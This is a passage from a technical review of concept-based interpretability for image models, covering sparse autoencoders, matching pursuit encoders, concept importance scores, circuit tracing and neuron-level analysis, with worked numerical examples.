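| SAE with ReLU and L1 | 83.9% |
| Semi-NMF | 67.4% |
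| Convex NMF | 55.5% |

An archetypal SAE, which restricts the dictionary to make it more stable, reached 89.3%. SAEs also reconstructed activations better at equal sparsity on three other large vision models.

The gap of 22 percentage points between semi-NMF and TopK must come from the optimization, because semi-NMF is at least as flexible as the SAEs. It allows any dictionary and any non-negative code, so every SAE solution in this comparison also satisfies its constraints, and the best semi-NMF solution at a given sparsity is at least as accurate as the best SAE. Fel, Lubana and colleagues trained both NMF variants by gradient descent with an L1 penalty, but the penalty alone is an unlikely explanation, because the ReLU SAE also had one and did much better. The advantage of SAEs here is practical rather than theoretical, since they are easier to train well at this scale.

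The 1.28 million ImageNet images yield more than 250 million patches for DINOv2, and training passed through them 50 times. By comparison, ACE clusters about 7,000 image segments for one class.

In a larger archetypal SAE dictionary of 16,000 concepts, the researchers found some that people would be unlikely to propose in advance. One was active on the shadows of dogs, and another followed the edges of flower petals. A third was active on barbers but not on their clients, so it evidently depended on a person's role in the scene as well as on appearance. For rabbits, the dictionary had separate elements for ears, faces and paws. These examples show what an overcomplete dictionary can contain, but the researchers selected them, so they don't show how common such clear concepts are.

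### Matryoshka SAEs for general and specific concepts

Bussmann and colleagues designed Matryoshka SAEs to prevent specific concepts from absorbing general ones. The first few dictionary elements must reconstruct the activations as well as they can on their own, and so must a longer list that includes them, and so on up to the full dictionary. A short list has no room for every breed of dog, so it reconstructs the activations better with a "dog" element that is active for all dogs. Later elements can add the details.

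Zaigrajew and colleagues nest the number of active elements instead. Their SAE is for CLIP, the model that matches pictures with phrases. It applies TopK to the same encoder output with s = 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and adds up the reconstruction errors:

α₁‖a − â₁‖² + α₂‖a − â₂‖² + … + αₕ‖a − âₕ‖²

The strongest element alone must give a rough reconstruction, and more elements refine it. The weights αᵢ can be equal, or larger for smaller values of s, which favors sparser codes. After training, the user can apply any limit or none, so different images can use different numbers of concepts.

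The following ImageNet results are for a dictionary of 6,144 elements, compared with CLIP's 768 dimensions. The last column shows how often a classifier trained on CLIP's output made the same prediction when given the reconstruction instead.

| SAE | Zeros in the code | Variance unexplained | Same prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, λ = 0.001 | 55% | 0.2% | 99.5% |
| ReLU, λ = 0.003 | 65% | 0.4% | 99.4% |
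| TopK, s = 64 | 95% | 17.2% | 93.0% |
| TopK, s = 256 | 90% | 1.1% | 98.7% |
| Matryoshka, equal weights | 75% | 0.2% | 99.5% |
| Matryoshka, more weight on small s | 83% | 0.7% | 98.7% |

(Limits of 64 and 256 would imply 99% and 96% zeros, so the evaluation apparently did not enforce them.)

The Matryoshka SAE with equal weights is as accurate as the more accurate ReLU SAE and has a much sparser code. The sparser Matryoshka version is slightly more accurate than TopK at s = 256 but less sparse. It has 4 dead elements on the training set, compared with 296 for TopK.

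All of these codes are hard for a person to read. Even with 83% zeros, a code has about 1,050 active elements for an average image, more than the 768 numbers it is meant to explain. Many of the coefficients may be negligible, and the nested training should put the most useful elements first, but an explanation that lists only the strongest few loses much of the reported accuracy.

### Matching pursuit encoders

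Standard encoders choose all the active elements at once, so they can count the same activity twice when elements overlap. For example, suppose the activations are (3, 1) and the dictionary consists of the two axes and the diagonal. With W = D, the three elements receive the values 3, 1 and 2.83. TopK with s = 2 keeps the first axis and the diagonal, and the reconstruction is (5, 2) instead of (3, 1) because both elements account for the same activity in neuron 1. A learned encoder can reduce this double counting but has to use the same weights for every input.

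Matching pursuit, an algorithm from the 1990s, chooses one element at a time. It starts with the full activations as the residual r, the part still unexplained, and repeats three steps:

1. Find the element d with the largest inner product r · d.
2. Add r · d to the coefficient of d.
3. Subtract (r · d)d from the residual.

For (3, 1), the algorithm first selects the first axis with a coefficient of 3. This leaves a residual of (0, 1), which matches the second axis better than the diagonal, so the second step selects that axis and makes the reconstruction exact. When the dictionary elements have length 1, each step reduces the squared length of the residual by (r · d)², where r is the residual before the step and d is the selected element, so the error never increases.

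However, the algorithm is greedy and can make a bad early choice. For (3, 2), it starts with the diagonal and a coefficient of 3.54, which overshoots neuron 2. The residual is (0.5, −0.5). The first axis removes the 0.5, but no element can remove the −0.5 with a positive coefficient. The algorithm misses the exact two-element code, which has coefficients of 2.83 for the diagonal and 1 for the first axis.

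In *From Flat to Hierarchical*, Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) used matching pursuit as the encoder of an SAE, called MP-SAE, to capture hierarchies in which a specific concept adds something to a general one. They tested it on 20 synthetic concepts: 11 parents, three of which had three children each. ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs merged children with their parents. A Matryoshka SAE separated the levels but distorted the relations among siblings. MP-SAE recovered both the levels and the sibling relations when siblings overlapped little or moderately, but did worse when they overlapped heavily.

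On DINOv2, CLIP and two other vision models, MP-SAE explained more variance than the standard designs at comparable sparsity. Its dictionary contained more overlapping elements, but the ones it selected for a single input overlapped less. Users can change the number of steps after training. Extra steps improved the reconstruction every time, whereas a TopK SAE could get worse when allowed more elements than in training. The main drawback is speed, since each step depends on the one before. Costa and colleagues built MP-SAE to suit hierarchical concepts and expect it to do less well where concepts have no hierarchy.

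A companion paper by the same group, *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), shows the order of selection on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. The first elements selected tended to look like whole digits, and later ones added pen strokes. This fits a coarse-to-fine order, although the SAE worked on pixels rather than a network's activations.

Matching pursuit can also reduce the number of dead elements. *Towards scientific discovery with dictionary learning* (Donhauser, Ulicna et al., 2025) extracted concepts from a model trained on microscope images of cells. TopK left 8,026 of 8,192 elements dead, while the paper's version of matching pursuit, which selects five elements per step, left 341. In a standard SAE, an element can die when its encoder weights stop activating it, because the reconstruction error then no longer updates it. Matching pursuit has no separate encoder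 weights, so an element can become active again whenever it matches some residual.

The contrast is probably not typical. Fel, Lubana and colleagues report no dead elements for TopK on DINOv2, so the data and training settings must matter a lot. Donhauser and colleagues also replaced one of any two nearly parallel elements with a random vector every 100 training steps, which may have helped.

### Concepts shared between images, text and models

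Costa and colleagues trained SAEs on equal numbers of images and captions, which CLIP places in a common space. Most elements in the standard designs responded to only one of the two. MP-SAE had many more elements that responded to both, as a single "dog" element would to pictures of dogs and captions about them. Costa and colleagues suggest that MP-SAE's first steps remove whatever is specific to images or to text, which leaves the shared content for later steps.

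The number of concepts that count as shared between images and text depends on the test. Lanza, Lee and Wermter (2026), in *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models*, studied a TopK SAE with 131,072 elements inside LLaVA-NeXT, a model that answers questions about pictures. For each of the first 5,000 elements, a larger model proposed one label from the images that activated it most and another from the texts. About 2,100 elements received no label, and only 249 received both. The two labels agreed for 223 of those 249 at a similarity threshold of 0.7, 132 at 0.8 and 23 at 0.9.

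Universal SAEs extend the same idea to several vision models. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but all share a common code, and the code computed from one model's activations must reconstruct the activations of the others. An element that works for all the models is a candidate for a concept they share. This avoids matching separately trained dictionaries afterwards, but the training itself favors shared elements, so finding them may not mean that the models learned the same concepts independently.

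### How DINOv2's concepts are organized

When a dictionary contains thousands of concepts, researchers can study how those concepts relate to each other. In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained an archetypal SAE with 32,000 elements on DINOv2, about 42 for every neuron. It explained more than 88% of the variance with an average of eight active elements per token. A transformer keeps a vector, called a token, for each image patch. DINOv2 also has a class token, which summarizes the image, and the version used in the study has four registers, which are extra tokens that belong to no patch.

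The researchers then examined which concepts contributed most to linear models that use DINOv2's activations for three tasks. Classification used a wide range of concepts, while segmentation (outlining objects) and depth estimation used smaller groups. The top 50 concepts for segmentation all followed the edges of objects. To study depth, they blurred or filtered the images to remove particular cues and recorded which concepts changed. The concepts fell into three main groups, which responded to converging lines, to shadows, and to changes between sharp and smooth texture, though some responded to a mixture of these.

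The most surprising concepts for classification were those named "Elsewhere". For rabbits, such a concept is active on most of the image except the rabbit, but covering the rabbit makes it disappear. A heatmap of its code would therefore wrongly suggest that the model relies on the background. In a transformer, a patch's token can contain information from the whole image, so a concept can be active in one place because of something in another.

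Only one concept was exclusive to the class token, but hundreds were exclusive to the registers. The register concepts that were examined described properties of the whole image, such as lighting, motion blur or lens distortion. Three other concepts were active throughout the dataset, contrary to the assumption that every concept is rare. They indicated whether a patch was on the left, on the right or at the bottom of the image.

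The directions were also less evenly spread than the superposition hypothesis suggests. Many clustered together, and some pairs pointed in nearly opposite directions, such as those for white and black shirts. Concepts that often occurred together were only slightly more likely to have similar directions (r = 0.28).

Part of this pattern may come from the SAE, which makes the clusters weaker evidence about DINOv2. The SAE's codes cannot be negative, so it needs two opposite elements to represent both ends of one scale. Its dictionary elements are also averages of real activations, which tends to make them similar. In the earlier comparison on DINOv2, the stable rank, a rough count of the directions over which a dictionary spreads, was 5.9 for the archetypal SAE and 141.6 for TopK.

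Fel, Wang and colleagues also examined the tokens without a dictionary. Within one image, the tokens varied along a few directions and changed smoothly from patch to patch, even after the researchers removed the information about position. To explain this, they propose the Minkowski representation hypothesis. It describes a token as a sum of several mixtures:

x = Σᵢ Σⱼ zᵢⱼ aᵢⱼ, where zᵢⱼ ≥ 0 and Σⱼ zᵢⱼ = 1 for each group i in use

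Each group i contains a set of landmark points aᵢⱼ. A token might lie near "rabbit" in a group of animals and near "brown" in a group of colors. A concept is then a point or a bounded region instead of a direction. Moving a token toward "rabbit" would strengthen the concept only until the token reached that landmark, whereas movement along a direction has no end point.

The main argument for the hypothesis comes from the design of transformers. An attention head, the part that passes information between tokens, outputs a weighted average of vectors, with non-negative weights that sum to 1. The attention layer then adds the outputs of several heads. This proves that the layer's output has the proposed form. However, the transformer adds that output to earlier activations and applies further nonlinear steps, so the proof does not cover the final tokens.

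The experimental evidence is preliminary, as the researchers stress. Straight lines between two tokens soon left the region where real tokens lie, while paths through neighboring tokens stayed close to it. Ten landmarks per image also reconstructed the tokens more accurately than an SAE did. That comparison favors the landmarks because they are fitted to a single image, while the SAE uses one dictionary for all images.

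If the hypothesis is correct, activations from one layer do not always determine the original groups. For example, a regular hexagon is both the sum of two triangles and the sum of three line segments, so the shape alone does not determine which were added. Fel, Wang and colleagues suggest using attention weights and earlier layers to recover the missing information. None of the dictionary methods described so far does this.

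## How much each concept matters to a decision

A dictionary that rebuilds a network's activations well can contain concepts that barely affect its prediction. Fel, Boutin and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a St Bernard. A "grass" concept may be needed to rebuild the activations because the network detects the grass, but the network might give the same label without it. The objective ‖A − ZDᵀ‖²_F contains no class scores, so it can't distinguish concepts that affect the label from those the network only detects.

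Importance scores are meant to measure how much each concept matters to a model's decision. To compute them, one rebuilds the activations from an image's code z as zDᵀ, passes them through g, and measures how the class score responds when a coefficient changes. Heatmap methods similarly measure how the score responds to changes in pixels, so most of them also work on concepts. Fel, Boutin and colleagues adapted seven of them.

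### Scores from derivatives

Let gᵢ′(z) be the derivative of the class score g(zDᵀ) with respect to the coefficient of concept i, which is the rate at which the score rises as the concept becomes stronger. The TCAV score, which ACE uses, is the share of a class's images in which gᵢ′(z) is positive. It ignores the size of the derivative, so a concept that raises the class score very slightly in every image gets the maximum TCAV score of 1.

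ICE averages the derivative instead of counting its signs. At the last convolutional layer of a ResNet50, where g is linear, the average is dᵢ · w, the inner product of the concept's direction and the classifier's weights for the class. Zhang and colleagues chose this layer partly because a concept's weight is the same there for every image. At earlier layers the derivative varies from image to image, so the average is only an estimate.

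A concept's weight doesn't depend on how much of the concept a photograph contains. Gradient times input corrects this by multiplying the derivative by the concept's coefficient zᵢ, which gives zᵢgᵢ′(z).

This score can fail when the output levels off. Suppose the class score equals a concept's coefficient up to 1 and then stays at 1. At a coefficient of 2 the derivative is zero, so gradient times input is also zero, even though removing the concept would lower the class score by 1. Integrated gradients averages the derivative along a straight path from an empty code to the actual one:

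zᵢ ∫₀¹ gᵢ′(αz) dα

In the example, the derivative is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so the result is 2 × ½ = 1.

### Random masks and the Sobol index

Fel, Picard and colleagues distrust derivatives because the gradients of large networks are noisy, and noisier the farther a layer is from the output. CRAFT therefore makes large random changes to the code:

1. Draw a mask M of k random numbers, each uniform between 0 and 1.
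2. Multiply every coefficient by its number, so that 0 removes a concept and 1 leaves it unchanged.
3. Rebuild the activations and compute the class score, Y = g((z ∘ M)Dᵀ).
4. Repeat with many masks and measure how much Y varies.

The total Sobol index of concept i is

Sᵢ = E[V(Y | M₋ᵢ)] / V(Y)

where E is an average, V is a variance, and M₋ᵢ contains the random numbers of all the other concepts. The numerator is the variance that remains, on average, when only concept i can still change.

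The index is called "total" because it includes interactions between concepts. If Y = M₁M₂, for example, the first concept matters only when the second is present. Each concept has a total index of 4/7, or about 0.57. The two indices add up to more than 1 because both include the same interaction.

### One photograph, seven scores

The dictionary with fur = (2, 1, 0) and grass = (0, 1, 2) shows how the scores differ. Suppose a photograph contains one unit of each, so its activations are (2, 2, 2). For the class "St Bernard", the final layer weights the three neurons by (1, 0, −0.5). Fur contributes 2 × 1 + 1 × 0 + 0 × (−0.5) = 2 to the class score, and grass contributes −1. If the layer has no constant term, the class score is 1.

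| Score | Fur | Grass |
|---|---|---|
| TCAV score | 1 | 0 |
| ICE's weight | 2 | −1 |
| Gradient times input | 2 | −1 |
| Integrated gradients | 2 | −1 |
| Occlusion | 2 | −1 |
| RISE | 1.5 | 0 |
| Total Sobol index | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Occlusion is the drop in the class score when a concept's coefficient becomes zero. RISE is the average class score over random masks that leave the concept at full strength. (The appendix by Fel, Boutin and colleagues has half these values for integrated gradients, apparently by mistake, since the scores should add up to the total change in output. The ranking is the same either way.)

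The Sobol indices follow from Y = 2M₁ − M₂. A uniform random number between 0 and 1 has a variance of 1/12, so fur contributes 4/12 to the variance of Y and grass contributes 1/12, or 80% and 20% of the total. Because the weights are squared, the index of 0.2 doesn't show that grass counts against the class. The TCAV score does show the direction, but it would be 1 for any concept with a positive weight, however small.

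If another photograph has half a unit of fur and one and a half units of grass, the contributions become 1 and −1.5, while ICE's weights are still 2 and −1. The Sobol indices are now 0.31 for fur and 0.69 for grass, so grass ranks as the more important concept even though it lowers the "St Bernard" score.

### Deleting and inserting concepts

Deletion tests in concept space change only the code, whereas ACE's removal tests changed the image. They set the coefficients to zero one at a time, starting with the top-ranked concept, and record the class score after each step. Insertion tests start from an all-zero code and restore the concepts in the same order. A good ranking makes the score fall quickly during deletion and rise quickly during insertion, and the area under each score curve summarizes the result.

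For the first photograph, deleting fur and then grass takes the score from 1 to −1 and then to 0. Deleting grass first takes it from 1 to 2 and then to 0, which is worse because the area is larger. Inserting fur first takes the score from 0 to 2 and then to 1, and inserting grass first takes it from 0 to −1 and then to 1.

A third test, called μFidelity, repeatedly removes a fixed number of randomly chosen concepts. It computes the correlation between the drop in the class score and the sum of the removed concepts' importance scores. Unlike the other two tests, it depends on the size of the importance scores as well as their order.

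These tests don't require gray patches or cut-out segments, but they have a similar weakness, because removing a concept that nearly always appears with another can produce activations unlike those of any photograph.

### Why four scores are optimal at the last layer

Fel, Boutin and colleagues proved that gradient times input, integrated gradients, occlusion and RISE all rank concepts optimally in the deletion and insertion tests when the concepts come from the penultimate layer, which feeds the linear layer that computes class scores. They also proved that all four are optimal for μFidelity in this setting, with a correlation of 1.

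The class score is a sum in which concept i contributes cᵢ = zᵢ(dᵢ · w), so deleting a set of concepts lowers the score by the sum of their contributions. Deleting concepts in order from largest contribution to smallest therefore gives the largest possible drop for any number of deletions. The published proof uses matroids, mathematical structures in which picking the best available item each time gives the best overall result.

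Gradient times input, integrated gradients and occlusion all equal cᵢ in a linear layer. RISE equals half of cᵢ plus a constant shared by all concepts, so it ranks them in the same order. Other scores can rank concepts differently. ICE's weight leaves out the coefficient, so a concept with a weight of 3 and a coefficient of 0.1 ranks above fur although it contributes only 0.3. The Sobol index is proportional to cᵢ², so a large negative contribution can rank above a smaller positive one. In the second photograph, deleting concepts in order of their Sobol index would remove grass first and raise the score from −0.5 to 1. VarGrad, one of the seven adapted methods, measures how much the derivative varies under noise, so it is always zero in a linear layer.

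At earlier layers, contributions no longer add up. Suppose the class score is z₁ + 2 max(z₂, z₃), which a layer with ReLUs can compute, and all three coefficients are 1. The score is 3. Deleting the first concept lowers it to 2, while deleting either of the others alone changes nothing. But the best pair to delete is the second and third, which lowers the score to 1. No deletion order therefore gives the largest possible drop after both one deletion and two. Occlusion also gives the second and third concepts a score of zero, although together they account for two thirds of the output.

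Fel, Boutin and colleagues tested eight importance methods on four blocks of a ResNet50, using ten ImageNet classes. On all three faithfulness tests, the scores tended to be better near the end of the network.

The theorems apply to the class score before the network converts it into a probability. A probability also depends on the scores of the other classes, so deleting a concept can lower the score for "St Bernard" but raise its probability if the concept raised another class's score even more. The optimality also applies only to the ranking of the concepts, so even a dictionary of meaningless directions has an optimal ranking.

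### How Sobol compared with TCAV

Fel, Picard and colleagues tested whether Sobol indices rank CRAFT's concepts better than TCAV scores do. They ran deletion and insertion tests on a ResNet50 with 100,000 randomly chosen ImageNet images and repeated them with five random seeds. The Sobol ranking produced steeper curves in both tests. It also did better than the TCAV ranking when they replaced NMF with PCA or either of two other factorizations.

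The advantage was consistent, but TCAV is a weak baseline at the last layer. The derivative there is the same for every image, so the share of images with a positive derivative is either 0 or 1, and all concepts with positive weights tie for the top score. ACE mostly avoids this because several nonlinear layers follow the one it uses. The theorems also imply that plain gradient times input would do at least as well as Sobol indices at the penultimate layer. The case for Sobol indices is stronger at earlier layers, where concepts interact and derivatives are noisier. Fel, Boutin and colleagues chose integrated gradients for their later analysis, which used the penultimate layer.

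### Prevalence and reliability

Averaging over a whole class can give the same importance to a concept that is strong in a few cases and one that is weak in many. In their study of DINOv2, Fel, Wang and colleagues measured each concept's importance by multiplying its average coefficient by its weight in the linear model for the task. If two concepts have equal weights, one with a coefficient of 10 in 1% of cases is as important by this measure as one with a coefficient of 1 in 10%.

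Fel, Boutin and colleagues use the scores for each image to find its most important concept. A concept's prevalence is the share of images in which it ranks first. Its reliability is the network's accuracy on those images.

For the ImageNet class "lemon", a ResNet50's most prevalent concept was the texture of the peel, which ranked first in about 90% of the images. The others were the shape of a lemon wedge, green objects hanging on a tree, and "pile of round, yellow objects". When the pile ranked first, the network was right only 40% of the time, which makes sense because many other round, yellow things are sold in piles.

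These scores also help explain particular mistakes, and they show that even the most prevalent concept can cause one. The network classified an orange as a lemon mainly because of its peel, and it misclassified a cathedral roof because of its wedge shape.

Prevalence and reliability are simple measures, but they leave a lot out. A concept that ranks second in importance in every image has a prevalence of zero. The three less common lemon concepts together account for only about 10% of the images, so their reliability may be based on few examples. Low reliability also doesn't prove that a concept caused the errors. Piles of fruit, for example, may be hard to classify for other reasons, such as the small size of each fruit.

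### Active features and influential features

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) produce thousands of elements, often called features, and researchers frequently select those most active for a class. *SALVE* (2025), which uses SAE features to guide edits to a vision model's weights, ranks features by the absolute value of their average activation for each class and describes this ranking as a heuristic.

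*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (October 2026) gives one example, from a language model, of how such a ranking can go wrong. A statistical test selected 39 features associated with a task. Removing the top-ranked feature barely changed the probability of the word "Turkish", while removing the feature ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403, although this changed the activations only a quarter as much. The same thing could happen in a vision model, for example with grass in a photograph of a St Bernard.

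*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that clear example images may not establish whether a feature influences the model. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) treats SAE features as hypotheses to test with controlled experiments.

### Finding what activates a feature

It can also be unclear what a feature in a vision transformer responds to. This is true of DINOv2's "Elsewhere" concepts, which were among the three most important concepts for several ImageNet classes. In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) looked for the patches that cause a feature to activate, which may differ from the patches where it is active.

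For a given image, CaFE estimates how much each input patch contributed to an SAE feature's activation by working backward through the SAE encoder and the vision transformer. It was applied to Matryoshka SAEs, one trained on each layer of a CLIP vision transformer. One feature, named "Despair", was most active on a patch of background floor. CaFE traced this activation to spilled pills elsewhere in the picture, and the feature was active only when the pills appeared together with a frowning face. Someone who looked only at the most active patch would have been unlikely to guess this.

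To test CaFE, Han and colleagues started with a blank image and inserted patches in CaFE's order of importance. The feature's activation recovered much faster than when they inserted the most active patches first. CaFE's order did slightly better even for features that were active in the expected place. A mostly blank image is an unusual input, like ACE's padded segments, but the test used such images for both rankings.

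Han and colleagues then inspected the first 100 features of each layer by hand. Features whose active patches didn't match their causes were rare before layer 9, and their share peaked at about 14% in layer 22. These counts come from one model and depend on the researchers' judgment. They suggest that a map of where a feature is active is usually adequate but misleads often enough in late layers to need checking.

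### From CLIP's features to its answers

CaFE links the image to a feature. In *From What to How*, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) also linked features to the output. They trained TopK SAEs with 30,000 elements on the last block of several CLIP models and scored each feature by gradient times input. The output is the cosine similarity between CLIP's vectors for an image and a phrase, which measures how closely the vectors align in direction.

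Cosine similarity isn't linear, so the optimality theorems don't apply even though this is the last block. Suppose two features point along the axes (1, 0) and (0, 1), an image contains one unit of each, and the phrase's vector is (1, 0). The similarity is 0.71. Removing the second feature raises it to 1, because the image's vector then points in the same direction as the phrase's, so the second feature's true effect is −0.29. Gradient times input gives −0.35 for that feature, which is close, but it gives 0.35 for the first feature, half the true effect of 0.71.

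A common shortcut called the Logit Lens compares each feature's direction with the phrase and ignores the rest of the image. It gives the second feature a score of 0, missing its effect. Dreyer and colleagues compared several scores on 100 ImageNet classes with 50 images each. Deleting features in order of gradient times input lowered the similarity fastest, and inserting them in that order restored it fastest.

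They also searched for features that mattered far more than usual to a confident wrong match. This turned up more than 220 failures, including confusion between the two meanings of "crane" and errors caused by text in the picture. The search was automatic, but they inspected the flagged features by hand.

In the most convincing test, Dreyer and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the output of a medical CLIP model to recognize melanoma. Two of the most influential features for the answer "not melanoma" responded to a red or pink tint in the background. When the researchers made the test images redder, accuracy on melanomas fell from 80.5% to 59.9%, while accuracy on other images rose from 68.1% to 82.8%. Because they changed the images and not the SAE's code, this result doesn't depend on how well the SAE reconstructs the activations. After they retrained the classifier with random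 changes along the direction of the red feature, the same tint lowered accuracy on melanomas by 5.1 percentage points instead of 20.6.

### Tracing features through the layers

Importance scores at one layer don't show how the network computes a concept. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) traces features from layer to layer. The researchers trained TopK SAEs on every layer of three vision transformers: DINOv2, CLIP and a standard ViT trained on labeled images. They then looked for circuits, which are small sets of connected features that account for a prediction.

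They estimate the importance of a link from an earlier feature u to a later feature d as

I(u → d) = (∂m/∂d)(∂d/∂u)(u − u′)

where m is the class score minus the average score of all classes, and u′ is the median activation of u in the dataset. The product approximates how much m would change if u returned to its usual level and affected the output only through d. The search starts with the k most important features in the last layer. It then selects the k features in the layer before with the strongest links to those, and continues back to the first layer. Activations are averages over all patches, which keeps the circuits small but discards most information about position.

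Faithfulness is the share of the class score that a circuit preserves when everything outside it is ablated. The following averages over circuits of different sizes come from 1,500 ImageNet images:

| How the features were chosen | ViT | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 30.2% | 27.5% | 27.0% |
| By total effect on the output | 64.9% | 58.9% | 50.7% |
| By links to features already chosen | 74.2% | 64.1% | 52.2% |
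| By links, with corrected gradients | 94.1% | 85.1% | 82.3% |

The largest gain came from correcting the gradients, which are noisy in vision transformers. This supports the concern that led CRAFT to use Sobol indices, although the method here still uses gradients.

Two other tests gave weaker results. Removing the best circuits eliminated more than 99% of the class score, but removing random ones eliminated 78–90%, so this test hardly distinguishes good circuits from bad. When the researchers ablated a circuit's features in one layer, its features in later layers weakened by about 54% on average, compared with 31–36% for random circuits. The links between features are therefore partly causal, but the selected features also depend on much that the circuit leaves out.

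In a circuit for a picture of a Granny Smith apple, features for green dominate the first layers, features for round shapes appear in layer 6 and round fruit in layer 8, and a feature specific to Granny Smiths appears in layer 9. In a circuit for "freight car", features for graffiti, containers and wheels feed into a feature for freight cars. Graffiti is common on the freight cars in ImageNet but doesn't define them.

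The researchers ablated such misleading features in seven classes already known to have them, choosing each feature from the circuit of a single image per class. Overall accuracy fell only from 84.9% to 84.8%. The network got better at separating real members of a class from images with only the misleading feature, with its score rising from 0.854 to 0.904, where 1 is perfect. A specialized method that analyzes all the training images of each class reached 0.917. This is good evidence that the features influence the decision and that findings from one image can apply to others, but it doesn't show that researchers could use the circuits to find a shortcut nobody had suspected.

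*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses transcoders instead of SAEs, on the grounds that SAEs do not cleanly expose causal relations between features. Transcoders resemble SAEs but imitate what a block of the network computes instead of rebuilding its activations. The researchers replace those blocks with transcoders, which gives a model whose features connect directly, and check the resulting circuits by intervening on them.

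### The part of the activations left over

All scores computed from zDᵀ describe the rebuilt activations. Suppose the St Bernard photograph's actual activations are (3, 0, 3). Its best code is still one unit of fur and one of grass, which rebuild (2, 2, 2) and leave a residual of (1, −2, 1). The true class score is 3 − 1.5 = 1.5, but the two concepts account for only 1. The other 0.5 comes from the residual, so ranking fur and grass cannot reveal it.

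The residual in this example contains a third of the squared activations, about as much as NMF left unexplained in the ResNet50 comparison described earlier. It also contributes a third of the class score, but the two shares need not match. With final-layer weights of (1, −2, 1), fur and grass would both contribute nothing, and the whole score of 6 would come from the residual. ICE's formula for the class score shows the residual's contribution as a separate term.

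Deletion tests usually start from the rebuilt activations, so they can't show the effect of anything the reconstruction has already lost. They can also lead us to attribute the reconstruction's errors to a concept. In the example, rebuilding the activations and deleting fur lowers the score from 1.5 to −1, a drop of 2.5, but fur contributes only 2. Comparing the score after deletion with the score of the rebuilt activations before deletion avoids this mistake.

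Another option is to keep the residual and subtract only the concept. At a linear layer this gives the correct drop of 2. But (3, 0, 3) minus fur is (1, −1, 3), and a layer that ends in a ReLU can't produce the −1. At an earlier layer, the rest of the network would have to process an activation unlike any it received in training.

This problem arises at every layer of a circuit. The SAEs in the residual replacement model leave up to 15% of the variance unexplained, so the model includes an error node in each layer to account for the remainder. One of these nodes appears in the circuit for a feature that detects the left side of objects. An error node can help a circuit reproduce the network's output, but it has no example images or name, so that part of the computation remains unexplained.

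## Single neurons compared with dictionary elements

Neurons reproduce a layer's activations exactly, so they leave no residual. Researchers had also studied individual neurons for years before they began to train dictionaries, and had developed good methods for doing so. Training a dictionary is worthwhile only if its elements are easier to understand than neurons or reveal more about the network's decisions.

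### Methods for studying a neuron

Network Dissection, which Bau, Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2017, names neurons automatically using Broden, the hand-labeled dataset mentioned earlier. Most of Broden's labels mark the exact pixels that show an object, part, material or color.

1. Record the neuron's activation at every grid position in every image, and find the threshold that only the highest 0.5% of these values exceed.
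2. Enlarge each grid of activations to the size of its image, and mark the region above the threshold.
3. For each labeled concept, count the pixels that lie in both the marked and the labeled regions, and divide by the number that lie in at least one of them.
4. Name the neuron after the concept with the highest ratio, provided that the ratio is above 0.04.

Suppose a neuron's marked regions cover 1,000 pixels, the "wheel" labels cover 3,000, and 600 pixels are in both. The ratio is 600 / (1,000 + 3,000 − 600) ≈ 0.18, so the neuron counts as a wheel detector, although 40% of its marked pixels show something else. Even an overlap of 154 pixels would be enough. A polysemantic neuron can therefore receive a clear name, and a neuron that detects an unlabeled pattern gets no name or the wrong one.

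Bau and colleagues also tested whether the neuron axes are special. They rotated a layer's activation space at random, which preserves all the information in it, and found far fewer concept detectors along the new axes. Neurons are therefore better units of explanation than random directions, but not necessarily better than directions chosen to fit the data.

A simpler method, which needs no labels, is to look at the photographs that activate a neuron most and try to work out what they have in common. But they may share more than one thing. If they all show dogs on grass, the neuron could be responding to the dogs or to the grass.

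Feature visualization is meant to avoid this ambiguity by synthesizing an image. It starts from random pixels and repeatedly changes them to increase the neuron's activation. In principle, the result contains only what the neuron responds to, but the plain method produces noisy patterns, so researchers add constraints that make the images look more natural.

These methods show what activates a neuron but not whether the network uses it. Researchers test whether it does by ablation, setting the neuron's activation to zero and measuring how the output changes. A neuron with an obvious meaning isn't necessarily important. In a 2018 study, Morcos and colleagues suggested that easily understood neurons matter less to a network than others.

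Neurons have practical advantages over dictionary elements. They require no further training, and the analyst doesn't have to choose a number of concepts or a sparsity penalty. A network's neurons are also the same in every analysis, whereas a learned dictionary can vary. In a layer that ends in a ReLU, setting a neuron to zero never produces a negative activation, but subtracting a dictionary element can.

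### Can people predict what activates a neuron?

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested how much people learn from such images. The study used InceptionV1, the network in which researchers had developed much of feature visualization. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a neuron and nine that activated it very little. They then chose which of two new photographs activated it strongly, which they would get right 50% of the time by guessing.

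In the first experiment, the 10 participants chose correctly 92% of the time when the example images were photographs and 82% of the time when they were synthetic. Without any examples, they were close to chance. Photographs also made people more confident and nearly four seconds faster. In a second experiment with 23 participants, accuracy was 91% with photographs and 72% with synthetic images, and experience with convolutional networks made no significant difference.

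Published examples of neurons are often hand-picked, which might make neurons in general seem clearer than they are. Borowski and colleagues found only a small, statistically insignificant difference between neurons selected for their clarity and neurons selected at random.

They had expected the synthetic images to beat photographs easily. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) offers a possible explanation for why they did worse. InceptionV1 processes synthetic images made for its last layer along very different paths from photographs through most of its layers. A synthetic image can therefore activate the right neuron for reasons that rarely apply to a photograph.

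The 92% is an upper bound, because Borowski and colleagues chose the photographs with the most extreme activations to make the task as easy as possible. The researchers were often surprised that participants had found the right image, because they couldn't see the reason themselves. Participants need some sense of similarity to choose correctly, but they don't necessarily need an idea of what the neuron detects.

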